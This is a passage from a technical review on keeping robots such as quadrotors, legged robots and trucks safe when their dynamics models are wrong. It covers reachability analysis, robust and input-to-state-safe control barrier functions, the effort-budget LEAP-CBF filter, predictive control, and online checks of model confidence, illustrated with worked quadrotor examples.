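A designer can instead get joint coverage by widening the ranges. Whatever the correlation, the probability that at least one range fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. For 95% joint coverage over 20 points, each range can have a 0.25% chance of failing, which raises z from 1.96 to about 3.02 and makes every range about 50% wider. Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* because their estimates of the model and the disturbance come from the same data and may well be correlated.

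A miss, where the true disturbance falls outside the assumed range, is not always dangerous. If the disturbance lies above the top of the range, the falling quadrotor brakes better than the analysis assumed. Fisac and colleagues prove that, under the safe policy, the probability that the safety value stays the same or rises at a given state is at least as high as the coverage there. For the falling quadrotor, only misses below the range are dangerous, and these are half of all misses, so the chance of no dangerous miss at 20 independent points is about 60%, compared with 36% for no miss at all.

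These figures concern one fixed but unknown function d(x). Flying through the same state a second time adds no new risk, because the error there is the same as before. Gusts and slipping feet, however, bring a new random error at every step. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, show that if a controller satisfies its safety condition with probability at least 1 − δ at each step, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. With δ = 0.1 and H = 20, the guaranteed probability is only 12%. They also point out that if the noise is unbounded, the system will eventually leave the safe set with probability 1, so a safety guarantee against such noise has to specify a finite time span.

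### Errors that grow with the command

Worn motors cause a larger model error the harder they work, so an error range that depends only on the state x must cover the full-thrust error even when thrust is low. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, avoid this by splitting the model into a part that does not depend on the command u and a part that multiplies it. Each part has its own error, so the total error is d₁(x) + d₂(x)·u.

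In the safety game, the opponent now picks d₂ after seeing the command u. The controller's best strategy is to push each command to its limit if that raises the safety value for every d₂ in the range, and to set it to zero if the range is so wide that the command might help or do harm.

Wang and colleagues trained five neural networks on the same data. The average of the five predictions is the model, and the range extends three standard deviations of those predictions on either side. They tested this with 300 training samples on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 0.6π radians (108°) of upright for 0.7 seconds. When they ignored model error, the computed safe set included unsafe states. They also tried conformal prediction, which sets a bound from the model's errors on data held back from training. This gave a single bound for all states, set by those where the model was least accurate,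 and the computed safe set was empty. A range that varied with the state but not with the command gave a usable safe set, and letting it vary with both gave a larger one that was still inside the true safe set.

The range of three standard deviations measures only how far five networks differ, so it does not guarantee 99.7% coverage of the real errors. Networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, and Wang and colleagues concede that their ranges may not reflect the real errors. Their hardware test is encouraging but small. A wheeled TurtleBot with a payload had to stay inside a rectangle. It drove out from two starting points that were classed as safe using the average model alone, but stayed in from two nearby points in the more cautious safe set.

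### Bounds without a probability

An engineer who knows how quickly the error can vary from place to place can bound it from measurements without statistics. Suppose the disturbance cannot change by more than 2 m/s² per metre of altitude. A measurement of −0.8 m/s² at 1 m then guarantees that the disturbance at 0.9 m is between −1.0 and −0.6 m/s². This limit on the rate of change is a *Lipschitz constant*, L.

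*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (Choi, Strong and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to compute a safe set without a model of the motion. The data are recorded states, commands and the rates of change that followed. At a new state x, each recorded command would produce a rate of change that differs from the recorded one by at most L times the distance between x and the recorded state. The method finds the most harmful rate of change within that range for each command, then chooses the command whose worst case is least harmful. If L is valid, the resulting safe set lies inside the true one.

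The test used a simulated XV-15, a tiltrotor aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to cruise. The procedure started from a small region in which a known backup controller keeps the aircraft safe. It ran one-second flights inside the current safe set, recomputed the set from the new data and repeated this 20 times. No flight violated a constraint, and the final set filled 51.6% of the volume of the true safe set.

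The constant L is itself an assumption, though. Choi and colleagues estimated L from existing flight data for the XV-15 and note that a tight value may be hard to find in advance. Too large an L shrinks the safe set, while too small an L voids the guarantee, so choosing L involves the same trade-off as choosing the error range directly. An L estimated from earlier data could be too small if, for example, a fan near the floor made the disturbance change much faster than anything in that data.

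Measurement noise requires a further allowance for error. The computer usually calculates a rate of change from two successive readings, and if each reading can be off by σ_x, the rate over an interval T can be off by 2σ_x/T. Lengthening T reduces this error but blurs real changes in the motion. Bajelani, Strong and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Direct Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Safe Set Computation*, extend the method to noisy data and work out the best T. In one of their simulations, an interval of 0.36 seconds gave a larger safe set than 0.05 or 0.8 seconds. More data fills the gaps between samples but does not remove the allowance for noise, because a worst-case analysis must consider that every reading might be off in the same direction.

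### The gap between a simple and a detailed model

Part of the error can be computed without measurement. In FaSTrack, the designer knows both the simple planning model and the detailed tracking model, and so can compute the largest possible gap between them.

Suppose the planner treats the quadrotor as a point that can stop instantly. If the point stops while descending at 1 m/s, a quadrotor at the same height and speed overshoots it by 1²/(2 × 3.5) m, or 14 cm, under the worst disturbance in the ±1.5 m/s² range. FaSTrack's safety margin is the largest such gap over all possible manoeuvres.

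This margin covers the simplifications in the planning model, but not errors in the detailed model beyond the range assumed in the game. If the real disturbance is −3 m/s², the overshoot grows to 25 cm. A plan that levels off 20 cm above the floor then ends in a crash, even though the planner and the tracking controller both worked as designed. FaSTrack makes it safe to plan with a crude model, but someone still has to choose the disturbance range for the detailed model.

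### How much data, and from how many runs?

Modares and colleagues start from a deliberately wide range and use recorded motion to narrow it. They study linear systems and describe the disturbance by a *probabilistic zonotope*, which adds Gaussian noise to a bounded set with flat, symmetric sides. The disturbances that acted during the recording have fixed but unknown values, and using the data to narrow those down rules out models that do not fit. Future disturbances remain random, so the data can only provide a bound on their likely size.

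In a simulation with two state variables, the researchers computed the region that the system could reach after four steps. Its area was 255.5 without the refinement and 115.2 with it, and would have been 15.6 with the true model. The refinement cut the area by more than half but left it over seven times as large as it would have been with the true model. Most of the reduction came from ruling out models, since more data cannot remove future noise.

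They also drove a one-tenth-scale car-like robot, pooled 261 steps of data from three runs and tested the result on another run. For target coverages of 90%, 95% and 99%, the computed regions contained the robot in 96.4%, 98.2% and 98.2% of cases. The last figure is below its target, although the paper reports that the guarantee was met. One test run is too little to show whether the guarantee holds.

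A range estimated from a single run was too optimistic and did not hold for new runs. Steps within one run share conditions such as battery charge and sensor calibration, so a thousand steps from one run can be weaker evidence about a new run than a hundred steps from each of three runs.

Mestres and colleagues collected a larger dataset for a harder task. A four-legged Unitree GO2 robot had to walk along a course 3 m long and 1 m wide, over a sideways-sloping wooden ramp covered in slippery plates. They recorded 5,000 steps of disturbance data on the course. Their safety filter used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average. Without a filter, or with one that assumed no disturbance, the robot consistently slid out of the permitted corridor. With the new filter, it succeeded in 4 of 5 runs.

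The improvement is clear, but with five runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The data also came from the same ramp as the test, so the result doesn't show how well the filter would work on another slope.

In their simulations of a similar corridor, limited knowledge of the noise reduced how much of it a filter could handle. A filter that used only the average effect of the noise could no longer find an admissible command once the standard deviation reached 0.03 m per step. The Hoeffding filter, with 3,252 samples, could find one at any level below 0.13 m. A filter that required safety under each of 113 sampled disturbances worked until the level reached 0.21 m, but took about 80 milliseconds to compute each command instead of 4. All three failed far less often than the theory allowed, so the conditions could be less cautious.

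### Errors in the measured state

A controller that relies on a camera or a satellite receiver has only an estimate of the state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, explain that the standard game cannot treat the sensing error as one more disturbance chosen by the opponent, because in that game the controller picks the best command for the true state. Finding the best rule for a controller with only an estimate is a different and harder problem.

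Lin and colleagues therefore check a finished controller instead of searching for the best one. They fix the control rule π, so the command is π(x + e), where e is the error in the estimated state. The opponent chooses both e and the disturbance, and the solution gives the smallest margin that this controller secures. If the controller is a neural network, finding the worst e exactly may be too hard. The analyst can then bound the commands that the network could give for any e in the range and let the opponent pick any command within those bounds. The result is still valid but more cautious, because the opponent can use commands that no actual error would cause.

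Suppose a rule applies full thrust when the estimated height falls to the braking distance for the estimated speed. For a quadrotor falling at 2 m/s, that distance is 57 cm under the ±1.5 m/s² range. If the altimeter can read 10 cm too high, braking may start 10 cm too late. If the speed estimate can be 0.2 m/s too low, the rule may use the braking distance for 1.8 m/s, which is 11 cm too short. To allow for both errors, the rule has to start braking 21 cm higher at this speed.

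Bajelani and colleagues simulated an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the centreline. Its position estimate could be off by up to 20 cm and its heading estimate by up to 2°. The safe set they computed from 2,000 recorded trajectories was visibly smaller than the exact one, mainly because the method treats every error within those limits as possible at any moment. Choosing the limits is harder for sensors than for forces. Lin and colleagues note that a range for e can always be made wide enough to contain every error in service, but they also mention tunnels, where a satellite receiver gets no signal. A range that covered both the open road and the tunnel would leave little or no safe set.

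### Worst-case ranges or probabilities

The main advantage of a worst-case range is that it requires few assumptions about the errors within it. They may be correlated, all push in the same direction, and continue forever. This makes the range suitable for a worn motor, whose error is the same on every flight, and for another vehicle whose pilot might do anything. It suits random noise less well, because noise often has no definite limit.

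Modares and colleagues quantified this objection. In one of their simulations, a fixed range that looked adequate failed in 0.037% of steps. The chance of at least one failure was about 4% over 100 steps and 31% over 1,000. When they widened the range until failures practically disappeared, the reachable region became two to three times as large as the probabilistic one. They argue that it is better to choose an acceptable risk openly and use it in the computation.

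The same arithmetic applies to their own method. With a permitted failure rate of 0.1% per step, it guarantees nothing over 1,000 steps, because the permitted failure rates add up to at least 100%. A probabilistic guarantee also depends on the assumed noise distribution. For simplicity, Mestres and colleagues assume that this distribution is the same everywhere and at all times, which can hardly be exactly true on a ramp with loose footing.

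Fisac and colleagues combine the two approaches. They use the Gaussian process to estimate a range that contains the model error with a chosen probability p, and the game then allows for any error in that range. A p close to 1 may leave the safe set small or empty, while a lower p allows a larger safe set but makes later measurements more likely to fall outside the range. This makes sense for errors specific to the machine or the place where it operates, since data can help estimate them and the worst-case analysis covers what remains.

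For noise that is new at every step, it seems more honest to promise a probability of safety over a stated time, but supporting that promise takes a great deal of data. A ten-minute flight with ten control steps per second has 6,000 steps. To keep the total risk below 1%, the probability of failure at each step can be at most about one in 600,000. Without assumptions about how rare the largest disturbances are, confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million independent steps without a failure, or 50 hours of flight. At the same rate, the 5,000 steps from the slippery ramp would cover about eight minutes.

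## What guarantee is left when the real dynamics leave the assumed range?

Suppose the designer assumed disturbances of up to D = 1.5 m/s², but the air really pulls the quadrotor down at 3 m/s². The vehicle is falling at 2 m/s. The filter lets it fall to 57 cm, where V reaches zero, and then commands full thrust. The design allowed for braking at 3.5 m/s² in the worst case, but the vehicle brakes at only 2 m/s² and would need a full metre to stop. Its speed v at the floor follows from

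v² = 2² − 2 · 2 · 0.57,

which gives about 1.3 m/s.

Even a small excess over the assumed disturbance limit causes a noticeable impact. If the excess is e, a vehicle that starts braking at V = 0 with speed v hits the floor at v·√(e/3.5). At v = 2 m/s, an excess of only 0.1 m/s² causes an impact at 0.34 m/s. However, a small quadrotor may well survive an impact at 1.3 m/s, the speed it would reach in a 9 cm drop.

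The standard guarantee no longer holds if d(x) lies outside the assumed range at even one state, including a state the vehicle never goes near. Several weaker results still hold in such cases, and they differ mainly in what the designer has to know about the error.

### One correct level of V is enough

A *level set* of V contains all the states with the same safety value c. Fisac and colleagues proved that if the assumed range contains the true disturbance at every state on one level set with c ≥ 0, the safe policy keeps the system in the region V ≥ c forever, even if the model is wrong everywhere else.

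The proof starts from the equation for V. Once V no longer depends on time, every state in the safe set has some command that keeps V from decreasing under any disturbance in the assumed range. If a state had no such command, V would still be changing there. The controller can therefore keep the state inside any region V ≥ c that it starts in, which makes every such region a robust controlled invariant set. The state can leave the region only through its boundary, V = c, where the model is right, so model errors inside the region can alter the state's path but cannot make it leave.

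Suppose the downward pull of 3 m/s² acts only below 30 cm, and above that height the disturbance never exceeds 1.5 m/s². Two filters use the same wrong range and the same safe policy but take over at different values of V. The filter that takes over at V = 0 starts braking at 57 cm. In the worst case, the vehicle is still falling at 1.45 m/s when it reaches 30 cm, brakes more weakly from there, and hits the floor at about 0.95 m/s. The filter that takes over at V = 0.3 starts braking at 87 cm, and the vehicle stops at 30 cm, just above the region where the pull is stronger.

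The condition is stricter than this example suggests, because a level set includes states at more than one height. For a falling vehicle, V = 0.3 means a height of 0.3 + v²/7, so the level set also includes a vehicle falling at 2.2 m/s at a height of 1 m. A downdraught of 3 m/s² acting on the vehicle in that state would break the condition. An error that occurs at 1 m only in slow flight would not break it.

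A higher level also leaves the quadrotor less room to fly. With c = 0.3, it can never descend to 0.1 m, one of the heights it was supposed to hold in the flight tests. Fisac and colleagues add that the result does not show which level to choose, or whether the model is correct at any level. The controller has to estimate both from its measurements.

### How long a correct model stays correct

A measurement shows only that the model is right at the current state. Fisac and colleagues also worked out how long this remains true as the system moves. Let s be the distance from the current disturbance to the nearest edge of the assumed range. If the disturbance lies strictly inside the range, it stays inside for at least

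Δt = s / ((L_d + L_D) · C_f).

L_d limits how fast the true disturbance can change from state to state, L_D limits how fast the assumed range can change, and C_f is the highest speed at which the state can move. In a time Δt the state moves by at most C_f·Δt, so the gap between the disturbance and the edge of the range shrinks by at most (L_d + L_D)·C_f·Δt. As long as that is less than s, the disturbance cannot reach the edge, whatever the controller does during that time.

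Suppose the quadrotor measures a disturbance of −0.8 m/s², which is 0.7 m/s² from the nearest limit of a fixed ±1.5 m/s² range. If the disturbance depends only on altitude and changes by at most 2 m/s² per metre, and the vehicle moves at no more than 2 m/s, the disturbance will stay within the range for at least 0.7/(2 · 2) seconds, or about 0.18 s. Braking from 2 m/s takes 0.57 s in the worst case, so one measurement within the range can't guarantee that the disturbance will stay there until the vehicle stops.

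The formula also requires L_d, a Lipschitz constant that is as hard to know as the one in the data-driven methods. At the edge of a fan's airstream, L_d can be so large that Δt is close to zero. The result is most useful as a reason to keep checking the model and to act before the measured disturbance reaches the limit of the assumed range.

### Violations that grow with the disturbance

If the disturbance is too large to keep the system in the protected set, the next best guarantee is a limit on how far the system can leave it. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) proved an early result of this kind in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. They showed that a system with a valid barrier function stays in its set and moves back if something pushes it slightly outside. Under a sufficiently small lasting disturbance, it therefore stays in or returns to a somewhat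 larger set, whose size grows with the disturbance. If the disturbance vanishes at the edge of the original set, the system still stays in that set.

The words "sufficiently small" matter. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, give the example

dx/dt = −x + x²·u,

where x must stay at or below 2. With u = 0 the state decays towards zero, so doing nothing is a perfectly safe policy. But if a constant disturbance of 1 adds to the command, a state that starts at 2 grows without limit and reaches infinity after 0.69 units of time. Nothing in the undisturbed behaviour warns of this. With the command u = −x² instead, a disturbance of size δ can never push the state beyond 2 + δ²/4.

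Kolathaya and Ames call a set *input-to-state safe* if the system always stays in an enlarged version of it, where the enlargement depends on the size of the disturbance and is zero without one. The designer achieves this by adding a margin to the barrier condition. In the version by Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, the controller must choose a command for which the model without disturbance predicts

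dh/dt ≥ −γh + b²/ε.

Here b is the change in dh/dt per unit of command, γ is the decay rate from the ordinary barrier condition, and ε is a positive number the designer picks. A smaller ε gives a larger margin.

Now let a disturbance of size up to δ add to the command. It can lower dh/dt by at most |b|·δ, so the real rate satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γh + b²/ε − |b|·δ.

Completing the square gives

b²/ε − |b|·δ = (|b|/√ε − √ε·δ/2)² − εδ²/4 ≥ −εδ²/4,

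and therefore dh/dt ≥ −γh − εδ²/4. When h has fallen to −εδ²/(4γ), the right-hand side is zero and h cannot fall further. The worst violation is thus εδ²/(4γ).

The designer doesn't need to know δ to build this controller. The formula bounds the violation for any δ, and if the disturbance is twice as large as expected, the bound grows at most fourfold. Alan and colleagues point out that the designer can also define a smaller set whose enlarged version still fits inside the original one. The real constraint then holds, but choosing the smaller set requires a value for δ, so the guarantee again depends on the disturbance staying within an assumed range.

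A small ε has its price even in calm conditions. One of their examples works like a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The barrier function is h = gap − speed, in metres and m/s, so the car must keep a gap of at least one second. The original controller stops 1 m from the obstacle, but a disturbance that swings between −3 and +3 m/s² repeatedly pushes the car out of the permitted set. With γ = 1 and δ = 3, the formulas give these values for the corrected controllers:

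| Choice of ε | Worst violation (m) | Stopping distance from the obstacle without disturbance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 11 |
| e^(2h − 2), which grows with h | 0.20 | 1.4 |

With a constant ε of 0.1, the correction acts everywhere, so the car stops much too far away. Letting ε grow with h fixes this by keeping the correction strong near the edge of the set, where it matters, and letting it fade in the interior. The proof still holds as long as ε never decreases as h increases.

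Alan and colleagues then simulated a heavy truck in detail, including its gearbox and brakes, following a car that brakes from 15 m/s to a standstill. A controller designed on a simple model avoided a crash but let the truck get closer than the required distance. Lowering ε to a constant 1.5 prevented this, which a constant 2.5 had not, but the truck then kept such a long gap at constant speed that other drivers would probably have cut in. Varying ε kept the required distance without the long gap.

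The same problem later appeared on a full-size truck. In the experiments in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022), the uncorrected controller violated its safety condition under hard braking because the real brakes responded differently from the model. After the researchers measured the difference and added the correction, the truck braked early enough. This is convincing evidence that the method works in practice, but the researchers had seen the disturbance before they chose the correction.

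### What the formula assumes about the actuators

The derivation assumes the controller can always produce the command the margin requires. In the car example, a car at the edge of the set must decelerate by at least speed + 1/ε, in m/s². With ε = 0.1 and a speed of 10 m/s, that is 20 m/s².

Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, studied the same example with a limit of 15 m/s². The smallest ε they tried, about 0.018 at the edge of the set, adds 55 m/s² to the braking command there. They proved that the actuators can satisfy the condition at a given state exactly when

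ε ≥ b² / R,

where R is the largest value of dh/dt + γh that the actuators can achieve without a disturbance. At the edge of the set R is 15 minus the speed, so at 10 m/s ε must be at least 0.2. Above 15 m/s, R is negative and no ε helps, because the car cannot keep the one-second gap even in perfect conditions. Li and colleagues also describe how to choose ε in advance so that the condition can be met at every state in the original safe set.

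That does not cover the states just outside the set, which the car reaches when the disturbance is large. In those states h is negative, so the condition requires more of the actuators than it does inside the set.

Input-to-state safety limits the damage from a disturbance the designer didn't plan for only if the actuators have enough strength in reserve. The quadrotor lacks that reserve when the barrier function is V with D = 1.5 and the true pull is 3 m/s². Even at full thrust, V falls at a rate of 3v/7, however negative it already is, until the vehicle stops. If the floor were not in the way, a fall that starts at V = 0 and 2 m/s would end at V = −0.43 m, and one that starts at 4 m/s would end at −1.7 m. The violation depends on the speed of the fall, and no choice of ε limits it to εδ²/(4γ), because the motors are already at full thrust.

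### Disturbances the controller cannot cancel directly

The derivation also assumes that the disturbance acts through the same channel as the command. Cohen, Ong and Ames (2026), in *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping*, call such a disturbance *matched*, because the controller could cancel it directly if its value were known. A draught that changes the quadrotor's vertical acceleration is matched, since thrust also changes that acceleration.

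Suppose the quadrotor hovers above the deck of a ship, which rises and falls with the waves. The deck's motion changes the quadrotor's height above it immediately, whereas thrust has to change the velocity first, so this disturbance is *unmatched*. While the vehicle hovers, b is zero, and no command can raise h immediately. A matched disturbance also acts through b and has no immediate effect on h either, but an unmatched disturbance still lowers h.

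Cohen and colleagues show that the margin then depends on how strongly the disturbance affects h. Wherever b is zero, the system's own motion has to provide that margin. The hovering quadrotor's height isn't changing, so the condition becomes γh > 1/ε. With γ = 5 per second and ε = 1 s/m, it fails below 20 cm.

A barrier function designed without disturbances therefore carries over automatically to a system with disturbances only if they are matched. For unmatched disturbances, Cohen and colleagues construct a new barrier function by *backstepping*. The designer first treats the velocity as the command and finds the velocity that would keep the vehicle safe, then designs the thrust to produce it. The method works for certain classes of systems, including quadrotors and wheeled robots. They tested it in simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane.

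### Limiting total effort instead of momentary size

A range that limits the disturbance only at each instant is a poor fit for shoves and gusts, which can be very strong but end quickly. If a gust can reach 20 m/s² for a fiftieth of a second, a range that includes it leaves the quadrotor with no safe set, even though the gust changes the vehicle's speed by only 0.4 m/s.

*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, September 2026) instead limits the disturbance's *effort*, a cost added up over time. The cost can be the absolute size |d|. For the quadrotor, effort is then in m/s and measures how much speed the disturbance has added or removed. The method fixes a fallback policy, such as full thrust, and defines J(x) as the least effort that can cause a failure from state x under that policy. LEAP stands for Least-Effort Adversarial Potential.

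For the quadrotor with full thrust as its fallback, the cheapest way to cause a crash is a single sharp downward kick straight away. The kick has to raise the speed of the fall to √(10·height), the most that 5 m/s² of braking can stop in time. So

J = √(10·height) − v.

At 57 cm and 2 m/s, a kick of 0.39 m/s is enough. At the same height in a hover, it takes 2.4 m/s.

The main theorem is that if J(x) is at least B at the start, the fallback policy prevents failure under every disturbance whose total effort stays below B. This follows almost directly from the definition of J as the minimum effort that can cause failure under the fallback. A filter that passes on the task controller's commands while J > B and switches to the fallback otherwise has the same guarantee. Before any failure, there is a last moment at which J equals B. The system follows the fallback from then on, so the disturbance's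 effort after that moment must total at least B.

With a budget of 1 m/s, a quadrotor falling at 2 m/s has to start braking at 90 cm. This makes it safe against the brief gust of 20 m/s², and even two in a row, but not against a steady pull of 3 m/s². The steady pull uses up the budget in a third of a second, and the vehicle needs a full second to stop. By the argument above, only the effort since J last equalled B counts, so weak draughts do not use up the budget over a long flight.

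So and colleagues compared LEAP with Hamilton-Jacobi filters on a *double integrator*, a point mass whose acceleration is the command plus the disturbance and whose position must stay positive. All filters faced the same disturbances, with peaks above the limits that the robust Hamilton-Jacobi filters assumed but a total below LEAP's budget. In the runs shown, the ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter and both robust versions had collisions, while LEAP had none. Over a wider range of settings, the robust filters matched LEAP's safety rate when they assumed larger disturbances, but then intervened more. The test disturbances satisfied LEAP's assumption and violated those of the other filters, so the comparison mostly shows the importance of choosing an assumption that fits the disturbance.

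Other tests were designed less in LEAP's favour. In one simulation, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross 12 m through a crowd of five agents moving at 0.9 m/s, which an adversary could briefly push towards it. Robust filters were not safe enough when they assumed small disturbances and made too little progress when they assumed large ones. LEAP did better than every robust filter tested. In another simulation, six vehicles had to swap places while their motors responded with a delay that was absent from training. LEAP performed best as the delay grew, though no theorem covers that case, because the delay's effect is neither brief nor limited in total.

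In the hardware test, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot had 30 seconds to follow a route of four waypoints without touching a small Crazyflie drone. In training, the drone kept a constant speed and heading, but in the test it randomly turned towards the Go2. LEAP had the best combination of safety rate and remaining distance to the last waypoint, followed by the robust Hamilton-Jacobi filter. In one encounter where the drone turned into the robot's path, the robot collided with it when using the ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter but avoided it when using LEAP.

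These results are good evidence for the approach, but the theorems apply only to the exact J. For systems of this size, So and colleagues approximate J with neural networks. An adversary learns the smallest disturbances that cause a failure, and the fallback policy learns to make failures require larger ones. They acknowledge that this procedure may not converge to the exact J and that the guarantees do not automatically extend to the learned version. If the adversary misses a small disturbance that would cause a crash, the learned J is too high and the filter acts too late. The exact J also depends on the fallback, and a poor fallback makes the filter unnecessarily cautious.

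### When predictive control finds no plan

Tube-based predictive control can fail before the vehicle is in real danger. In the earlier example, the planner needed 80 cm to stop from 2 m/s under disturbances of up to 1.5 m/s². Suppose a stronger gust leaves the quadrotor falling at 2 m/s at a height of 70 cm. If the gust has passed, full thrust would still stop it in time, because the stopping distance in the exact game is only 57 cm. But the optimisation has no solution under the tightened constraints, so the controller has no command to send.

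When the real dynamics leave the assumed range, the controller may be unable to find a plan that meets its constraints. Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances*, call this a loss of feasibility and note that practical controllers need a separate mechanism to deal with it. A wider tube allows for larger disturbances, but a disturbance beyond the new limit can still cause the same failure. If the disturbance has no limit, no tube can guarantee that a plan will always exist, as *Data-driven Distributionally Robust MPC* (2021) points out.

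Most practical controllers soften the constraints, so the planner may violate them with a penalty in its cost function. Köhler and Zeilinger soften the starting point. Their planner may begin from a fictitious state near the real one, and the cost function penalises the distance between the two. It plans from the fictitious state under the original constraints, so the optimisation always has a solution. If the disturbances fade, the distance shrinks to zero. Köhler and Zeilinger prove that the system remains stable under disturbances of any size and that the total constraint violation has a bound that grows with the disturbances. With a large enough penalty, the controller behaves almost like an ordinary one in calm conditions.

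In exchange, the controller no longer guarantees that the constraints hold. Köhler and Zeilinger consider robust predictive control better suited to systems that cannot tolerate any violation, although they also describe a version that satisfies the constraints for disturbances up to a chosen size and remains solvable for larger ones. When actuators are limited, their stability result also requires a system that settles by itself under a fixed command. A chemical reactor may meet this requirement, but a quadrotor does not, because at a fixed thrust any error in its vertical velocity persists and its altitude drifts.

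Even if a plan still exists after an unexpectedly large disturbance, the controller may have lost much of its tolerance for the next one. In *Anytime Primal–Dual Certification of the Maximum Disturbance Radius in Robust MPC*, Cai, Abdelghany and colleagues (2026) measure this tolerance by a state's *reserve*, the largest size of a disturbance set of a given shape for which the planner still finds a solution. For the quadrotor with the tube from the earlier example, the reserve at a height of 1 m and a falling speed of 2 m/s is about 2.0 m/s². If a gust leaves the quadrotor at the same speed but 15 cm lower, the reserve drops to about 1.6 m/s².

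Computing the reserve exactly means solving a full optimisation problem again, which the controller may not have time to do. Cai and colleagues instead calculate lower and upper bounds on it. The lower bound comes from repairing the old plan to fit the new state, because the repaired plan shows that at least this much tolerance remains. The upper bound comes from information in the old optimisation about which constraints limited the reserve. The computer can tighten both bounds and stop when they are close enough. In simulations with a tolerance of 2%, the method was a median of up to 4.97 times as fast as solving the problem again, and the bounds never failed.

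The method applies to linear systems with a fixed feedback rule, and its bounds hold only if a feasible plan still exists from the new state. It therefore measures how much safety is left after a shock but does not restore what was lost.

### What each result needs to know about the error

| Result | What has to be known or true | What then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safe set | The range contains the error at every state | No violation |
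| Level set of V | The range contains the error on one level set, and the filter uses that level | No violation |
| Local reliability time | The current error, and limits on how fast the error and the range change | The model stays correct for a short time |
| Input-to-state safety | The error acts through the command, and the actuators have enough strength in reserve | A violation of at most εδ²/(4γ) |
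| LEAP | The total effort stays below a budget | No violation |
| Predictive control with a relaxed starting point | No limit on the error, but the system must settle by itself if its actuators are limited | Stability and a bound on the total violation |

Only input-to-state safety and the relaxed predictive controller can be used without knowing how large the error is, and neither prevents violations. The results that do rule out violations require the designer to know something else, such as where the model is right or how long a strong disturbance can last. The level-set result fits a fan near the floor best, because the error is large but confined to one place. LEAP suits a robot that people may bump into better.

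None of them helps the quadrotor if a pull of 3 m/s² acts throughout the room and the filter waits until 57 cm to intervene. The range is then wrong on every level set, the reliability time is zero, and the motors have no spare thrust. The vehicle has to start braking at 1 m instead. It could detect this in time, because its acceleration on the way down exceeds the model's limit by 1.5 m/s².

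## How can a system notice during operation that its model is failing?

A standard safety filter does not use evidence that its model is wrong. It depends only on the safety value V and intervenes only at the edge of the safe set, even if the air pulls a quadrotor down twice as hard as the model allows. The edge is the worst place to discover a model error because the vehicle has no braking distance to spare.

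A better disturbance range would give a better safe set, but Fisac and colleagues note that recomputing the set can take seconds or minutes, while a vehicle falling from the ceiling of their room at 2 m/s reaches the floor in 1.4 seconds. Between updates, they therefore run a check that needs much less computation and estimates the probability that the true disturbance still lies in the assumed range. If that probability drops too low, the filter applies the safe policy, even if V is well above zero.

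### From an acceleration to a probability

The check begins with a new measurement of the disturbance, the difference between the measured and the predicted acceleration. Suppose it is −1.43 m/s².

Next, the computer updates the Gaussian process, the probability distribution over possible disturbance functions. Suppose that before the flight the disturbance at this state had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.75 m/s², so the assumed 95% range was ±1.47 m/s². If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.33 m/s², the updated mean is −1.2 m/s² and the updated standard deviation is 0.3 m/s² (all these figures are invented). The assumed range stays at ±1.47 m/s² because the stored safety value depends on it.

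The last step computes how much of the updated distribution still lies inside the old range. Fisac and colleagues call this probability the *local safety confidence* λ(x). For a range from d₋ to d₊ and an updated mean m and standard deviation s, it is

λ(x) = Φ((d₊ − m)/s) − Φ((d₋ − m)/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Here the formula gives Φ(8.9) − Φ(−0.9), or about 0.82. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter now applies full thrust. The reading of −1.43 m/s² was itself inside the range, so a simpler check of each reading against the limits would have raised no alarm.

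The standard deviation has a large influence on when the filter reacts:

| Updated mean (m/s²) | Confidence if s = 0.3 m/s² | Confidence if s = 0.75 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| −1.0 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| −1.2 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| −1.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The confidence drops below 0.9 when the estimated pull reaches about 1.1 m/s² if s = 0.3 m/s², or about 0.5 m/s² if s = 0.75 m/s². Fisac and colleagues simplified the prototype in their flight tests by using the standard deviation from before the new measurements. New measurements can only reduce the standard deviation, so their filter was more cautious than the exact calculation would have been.

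The threshold has to be lower than the range's intended coverage. Right after an update, the confidence equals that coverage everywhere, so with a 95% range, a threshold of 0.95 would leave no tolerance. A threshold just below 0.95 makes the filter intervene over small deviations, while a much lower one lets the vehicle continue when the disturbance may already be outside the range.

A confidence of 0.82 means only that, under the safe policy, V stays the same or rises at this state with a probability of at least 0.82. It implies nothing about a state 10 cm lower, and Fisac and colleagues describe the method as a useful heuristic for keeping the system out of unexplored and possibly unsafe regions. The method can also be too cautious. An updated mean of +1.2 m/s² would give the same confidence and trigger the same intervention, although a stronger upward push only helps a falling quadrotor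 brake.

### Confidence in a whole level set

To protect the vehicle for the rest of the flight, the check has to cover more than one state. The level-set result provides a condition for this, since the safe policy keeps the vehicle safe if the range is right at every state on a single level set of V. The *global safety confidence* is the probability that such a level set exists:

γ(x) = P(for some c between 0 and V(x), the range contains d at every state with V = c).

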